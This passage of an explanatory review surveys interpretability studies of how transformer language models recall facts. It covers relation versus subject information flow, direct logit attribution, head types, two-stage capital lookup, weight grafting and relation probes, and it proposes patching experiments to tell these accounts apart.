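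The usual relation effect is A − E. With the indirect route already closed, it becomes C − F. In the Michael Jordan example, the scores for A to F would be 9, 5, 7, 3, 4 and 4, so the relation effect would fall from 9 − 4 = 5 to 7 − 4 = 3. The difference of 2 comes from subject information that had passed through "sport".

An experiment could test the order by blocking the middle words' attention to the subject in every layer, then repeating the ordinary knockout from the last position one window at a time. If the late part of the relation curve disappears, it probably came from subject information. If it remains, relation information itself probably continues to arrive late, which would be much stronger evidence against a strict order than the existing curves.

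Blocking would also shift attention to other tokens and could disturb how the middle words represent the relation. Researchers could run a check without blocking by taking the vectors for "plays the sport" from the Mike Trout prompt and inserting them into the Michael Jordan prompt at every layer, while "of" can still attend to "Jordan". The relation is the same in both prompts, so if the scores shift from "basketball" towards "baseball", the relation words must have carried information about Trout.

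## Whether extraction must wait for the relation

In most transformers tested so far, relation information becomes decisive at the last position in an earlier layer than subject information does. The same order could occur if the model added separate contributions from the relation and the subject, so showing that extraction depends on the relation requires evidence about which components use the relation information.

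### The sequential argument

In the account by Geva and colleagues, the last position uses the relation to select one attribute of the subject. For "France's capital is", the argument has three steps:

1. Information from "capital" reaches "is" in a low layer.
2. It changes the queries at "is", so heads that copy capitals attend more to "France" and heads that copy currencies attend less.
3. The heads therefore copy "Paris" and not "euro", which settles the answer.

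Knockout and patching provide evidence for the first step. To test the second, researchers would have to change the relation information only in the queries and check whether the attention weights on "France" change. Comparing two ordinary prompts is not enough, because all positions compete for a head's attention. The word "currency" might attract more attention than "capital" and take weight away from "France" even if the query at "is" stayed the same.

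The third step needs the opposite test, in which the relation changes but the attention weights keep their original values. If the model still switches to the new relation's answer, the change in attention did not cause the switch.

The transplants by Wang and colleagues do not test either of these steps. When the transplanted state puts "capital" at the last position of a prompt about Brazil, the model answers "Brasília". It would also give this answer if the transplanted state raised the scores of all capitals and later heads raised the scores of everything Brazilian.

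### Adding up separate contributions

*Summing Up the Facts* proposes that models recall facts mainly by adding up separate contributions like these. It calls a mechanism additive if several components each raise the correct answer's score, they differ in which other answers they raise, and together they favour the correct answer even if some would not do so alone.

The study measures these contributions with *direct logit attribution* (DLA). A logit is a token's score before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The final vector at the last position is a sum of updates, so the logit of "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each component:

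logit of "Paris" = E_Paris · x^0 + Σ over layers of E_Paris · (a^l + m^l)

Here E_Paris is the row of the output matrix for "Paris", and x^0 is the token embedding. The formula treats the final normalization as a fixed scaling. The attention update a^l is a sum over heads, so each head has its own term, which can be split further by the tokens the head attends to.

DLA measures only a component's direct effect on the output. If a relation head changes a later head's query, and the later head then copies "Paris", DLA attributes "Paris" to the later head.

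The researchers used these scores to sort the heads for each relation:

- *Subject heads* draw more than ten times as much of the correct answer's score from the subject as from the relation words.
- *Relation heads* do the reverse, and raise many answers of the right type.
- *Mixed heads* fall between these limits and draw on both.

MLPs at the last position behave much like relation heads. They raise many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one.

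An example with invented logits shows how these contributions can produce an answer that neither source would choose alone:

| Source | Paris | euro | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| relation heads and MLPs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| sum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The subject heads alone do not separate "Paris" from "euro", and the other components alone do not separate "Paris" from "Rome". When their contributions are added, "Paris" has a probability of 84 percent among the three. Removing the second row lowers this to 49 percent, a relative drop of 42 percent. This is similar to the largest drops that Geva and colleagues measured for the non-subject positions, even though the subject heads copy exactly what they did before. Knocking out the relation can therefore lower the answer's probability considerably even if extraction does not depend on the relation.

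In Pythia-2.8b, across the 106 prompts, subject heads supplied 18 percent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLPs 30 percent. These figures leave out several components that lower the logit. The highest-ranked outputs also look like a sum of separate contributions. For the country of the Colosseum, the model ranked "Italy" first, followed by "Albania", a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and "Rome", which is connected to it but is not a country.

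The researchers also cut each group's direct path to the output and measured the model's loss, which rises as the correct answer becomes less probable.

| Relation | Normal loss | Subject heads cut | Relation heads cut | Mixed heads cut | MLPs cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
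| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

The relation heads matter a lot for countries and hardly at all for macronutrients. For most relations, though, a large part of the relation's influence goes directly to the output, without steering attention. This is good evidence that additive contributions exist, but not that steering is absent, because both DLA and this way of cutting paths leave out any effect on later queries.

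*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes another sign that information about the type of answer can be separate from the answer itself. In factual recall, components with small singular values can encode a wrong answer of the right type, so removing them improves accuracy.

*Summing Up the Facts* found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the models in which Geva and colleagues observed the early relation peak, but examined those models only briefly. Its dataset is small and mostly covers facts with clear categories, such as sports and countries. The threshold of ten it uses to separate head types is somewhat arbitrary.

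### Which heads could act before the relation arrives

The heads that the study names in Pythia-2.8b lie in the following layers, counted from 0 to 31:

| Type | Layers of the named heads |
|---|---|
| relation heads | 13, 14, 18 |
| subject heads | 16, 17, 18, 21, 22 |
| mixed heads | 17, 18, 21, 22, 23, 26 |

The relation heads start first, but the ranges overlap. Relation information could also arrive below layer 13 in a form that raises no answer's score, and DLA would not detect it.

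Head L22H17 shows that a head can extract an attribute without using the relation. In prompts about Michael Jordan, it attends to his name with very high weight, whichever attribute the prompt is about, and promotes the answer "basketball". It attends less to athletes who play other sports. Because its behaviour depends on who the subject is, it could extract the sport as soon as the subject's vector contained it. Sport heads in general still contribute "basketball" when the prompt is about Jordan's country, which the researchers describe as misfiring.

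Head L17H2 behaves more as the sequential argument predicts. It extracts facts related to countries and attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. Because it reads little from the relation words, the relation must affect it through the query. The researchers found only a handful of such cases, all involving countries, and judged the mechanism "relatively unimportant" in their examples. They had begun the project hoping to find heads that combine differently depending on the relation, but concluded that the model did not use enough relation propagation for that.

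This is the strongest evidence that extraction doesn't always depend on the relation, but it has gaps. Attention in some subject heads varied with the prompt in ways the researchers could not interpret, so they may have missed some influence from the relation. They also compared attention across relations only for subject heads. Mixed heads contribute more to the answer and are mostly in later layers than the relation heads, so relation information could reach them in time. It is unknown whether that information changes how strongly they attend to the subject.

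Relation heads seem to depend little on the subject. The researchers took the outputs of the top five relation heads from one prompt and inserted them into another prompt with the same relation but a different subject. Average performance did not fall for sports, while the difference between the two answers' logits fell slightly for countries.

### Carrying the subject first and finding the answer later

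So far, "extraction" has meant that attention copies the answer from the subject's position. Attention could instead bring only the subject's identity to the last position, where MLPs would produce the answer.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found signs of this in models from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). They gave each model one worked example followed by a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?" and projected the hidden state at the last position onto the vocabulary at each layer. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, "Poland" ranked first in layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" replaced it in layer 19. Across the models, the switch happened about two thirds of the way through the layers. The pattern was clearer in larger models and also appeared when the task was to capitalize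 a word or form a past tense.

In GPT-2 medium, the switch came from an MLP update. Merullo and colleagues saved this update and inserted it into the top six layers while the model processed a repeating list of random words that led it to predict "China". Nothing in the list suggested capitals. Across the countries tested, the update still raised the capital's average rank from about 10th to 3rd, and it put the capital first in 21.3 percent of cases.

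The same update works for different countries because the model can represent a capital roughly as its country plus a shift that all capitals share. With invented scores:

| | Poland | Warsaw | China | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attention has copied "Poland" | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| update for "capital of" | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| sum | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If attention had copied "China" instead, the first row would read 2, 0, 4, 2, and the same update would make "Beijing" the highest.

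The update in this step is a fixed vector, and a sum does not depend on the order of its parts, although the researchers' name for the step, "function application", suggests that the model needs the country first. Inserting the vector in any single layer from 18 upwards raised the answer's rank by about the same amount. In this form, the mechanism is another kind of additive recall, in which the subject supplies an identity instead of a set of attributes.

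*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) examines the same two stages without worked examples. Its main dataset combines 15 countries with 15 wordings of "the capital of X is". In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, two heads (L9H8 and L10H0) bring the country to the last position. The country becomes prominent in layer 9, and the capital overtakes it in layer 10 after the MLP update.

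They approximated each MLP update as a weighted sum of the head outputs and the incoming vector, plus a constant that is the same for every country. In layer 10, they compared this constant with the direction from the country's output vector to the capital's, within the plane that those two vectors define. The cosine similarity was 0.946, where 1 means the same direction. About one in ten random directions in a plane would match at least as well, so the result for a single pair is limited evidence. Larger GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7B gave similarities from 0.66 to 0.88, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

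The two stages partly overlap. L9H8 maps countries to capitals even when it receives only the country's raw token embedding, so the same head both carries the subject and extracts part of the answer.

L9H8 was also inactive in prompts about which company developed a product. Lv and colleagues take this to mean that the head is task-specific. But these prompts differ from the country prompts in both subject and relation, so the head may just respond to countries. Testing it on "The currency of France is" would separate the two explanations.

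Lv and colleagues also traced these heads' queries and keys back to lower layers to find what makes the heads attend to the country, but found only scattered heads with minimal individual effects. They suggested that several routes work together and compensate when one fails. This attempt comes close to testing the second step of the sequential argument but neither confirms nor excludes it. The best hint of an earlier relation signal comes from prompts such as "France's capital is", in which L7H8 attends to "capital" two layers before L9H8 brings in the country. Lv and colleagues suggested that L7H8 helps the model represent the task, but did not pursue this.

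### Arrival and extraction as different events

If attention copies only "Poland", subject information reaches the last position before the model has extracted the attribute. Lv and colleagues found this delay in Llama-2-7B and its chat version, counting layers from 0 to 31. The country's probability rose sharply in layer 19, although an MLP in that layer already pushed towards the capital. The main switch from country to capital came in layer 22. When Wang and colleagues ran patching experiments on the chat model, restoring the last position began to recover subject information in layer 16. The prompts differ, but the results suggest that measures of arrival and extraction can be several layers apart in the same model.

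The experiments on order mostly measure one or the other: knockout of the subject detects arrival, and extraction events detect the answer itself.

If attention heads copy the answer from the subject and the relation steers them, relation information must reach the final token before the subject's information does. If an MLP at the final token combines the two, the relation only has to arrive before that MLP acts, and the subject may arrive first. Extraction can therefore depend on the relation without the two transfers having to peak in a particular order.

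It is uncertain how many facts a model recalls by first copying the subject's name. Merullo and colleagues found this pattern for relations in which each subject has its own answer, such as countries and capitals. They did not find it for nationalities, official languages or kinds of animal, where many subjects can share an answer. Many subjects can also share a sport or an owner, and such relations are common in studies of recall. However, Lv and colleagues report a similar mechanism for products and their developers, even though one company can develop many products. Merullo and colleagues suggest that models may copy the bare name when the subject's position has not gathered the necessary facts, but they do not explain how this fits with the account of Geva and colleagues.

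### Facts learned in finetuning

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, finetuned Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2 XL on invented films and their casts. They then ran each original model, which had not been trained on these facts, with the finetuned weights at selected token positions. This let them control where the model could retrieve the new facts. Unlike activation patching, this method, called dynamic weight grafting, does not overwrite hidden states that earlier layers have computed.

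Using the finetuned weights at both the first actor's name and the last position restored nearly all of the finetuned performance. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. In some cases, one place was enough:

- With finetuned weights only at the last position, Gemma had the right co-star among its top five tokens in 53 percent of cases.
- With finetuned weights only at the actor's name, GPT-2 XL did so in 28 percent of cases.

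In the Gemma result, the actor's name passes through layers that never learned the new fact, so its vector cannot contain the co-star. The model must look up the co-star while processing the last position. The films are invented and no general rule connects one actor to another, so a fixed shift like the one for capitals would not work, and some component must store the individual pairs of actors.

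Nief and colleagues narrowed this down using Gemma and Llama 3 models that had already learned to answer this kind of question. Most of the performance came from the MLPs and the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, both at the last position in the top quarter of the layers. How attention chose its targets had little effect. For these facts, the lookup therefore happens late, after attention has brought in the actor's identity.

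GPT-2 XL and Pythia had much weaker recall at the last position. The account by Geva and colleagues, in which the subject's vector already holds the attribute, may therefore fit these older models better than Llama 3 or Gemma. But the models differ in many other ways, and they may not recall facts from a small synthetic dataset the way they recall facts from pretraining. The experiment also does not test whether the lookup depends on the relation, because every test prompt uses the same one, co-star.

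### Relation information that the model may not use

Relation information is easy to detect at the last position. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, linear classifiers picked the right relation out of five in up to 91 percent of cases when given the separate outputs of the attention heads, and in 75 to 87 percent, depending on the model, when given the full attention state.

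These results don't show that extraction uses the relation. Suppose one number in the last position's vector is 1 when the prompt asks for a capital and 0 when it asks for a currency. A classifier could read the relation perfectly from this number. But if the later layers and the output matrix give it zero weight, changing it would not affect the answer.

The classifiers could also detect the result of extraction. A head that copies "Paris" suggests that the prompt asked for a capital, even if the relation did not influence that head. The classifiers combine heads from all layers, so some of the signal may come from the answer.

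The classifier that used only what the heads copy from the first-mentioned entity reached 65 percent accuracy. The relation may have steered attention to the subject, but there are at least two other possible explanations. Some relations apply only to people or only to places, so the type of subject alone rules out some options. The prompts also show the whole sentence with blanks before the model fills it in, so the entity's tokens can collect relation information themselves. The study cautions that its attribution scores explain the classifier's decision, not the computation inside the model.

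Researchers could test whether the model uses the signal by removing the directions the classifier relies on and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, they would still need to determine whether the removal changed how the model attends to the subject or directly affected the answer's score.

### Which accounts can be true together

The accounts are mostly compatible. Pythia-2.8b contains heads that do not depend on the relation and at least one whose attention does. In GPT-2 small, one head carries both the country's name and part of the answer. A model can therefore use several mechanisms for one prompt, and different ones for different facts. The evidence contradicts the claim that extraction always has to wait for the relation. It is still unclear how much of a typical answer comes from steps that wait, especially in Llama models.

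The mechanisms differ in where they use the relation, and path patching could test this by changing what one component receives from another while everything else stays the same. For example, the subject's vectors are identical in "France's capital is" and "France's currency is" because the subject comes first. Researchers would run the first prompt but replace the information that "is" receives from "capital" with what it would receive from "currency". Only one kind of component would receive the replacement at a time.

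| What receives the changed relation | If the relation steers attention | If contributions simply add up | If MLPs look up the answer for each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| queries at the last position | "euro" gains on "Paris" | little change | little change |
| MLPs at the last position | little change | all currencies gain | "euro" gains most |
| the output directly | little change | all currencies gain | little change |

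The fixed "capital of" update belongs in the middle column because it raises all capitals equally. If a model combines mechanisms, the size of each change would indicate how much the corresponding mechanism contributes.

A second experiment would directly test whether extraction must wait for the relation. Researchers would keep the relation information out of the last position until a chosen layer, then add it to the residual stream there. If the relation steers attention, the model should lose the answer once the delay extends past the extracting heads, and if MLPs look up the answer, once it extends past those MLPs. Any contribution the relation information makes directly to the output would survive any delay.

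Both experiments should change the relation information from all heads together. Lv and colleagues found that individual heads had little effect. If several routes carry the relation, changing only one could make a model that depends on the relation look as if it doesn't.
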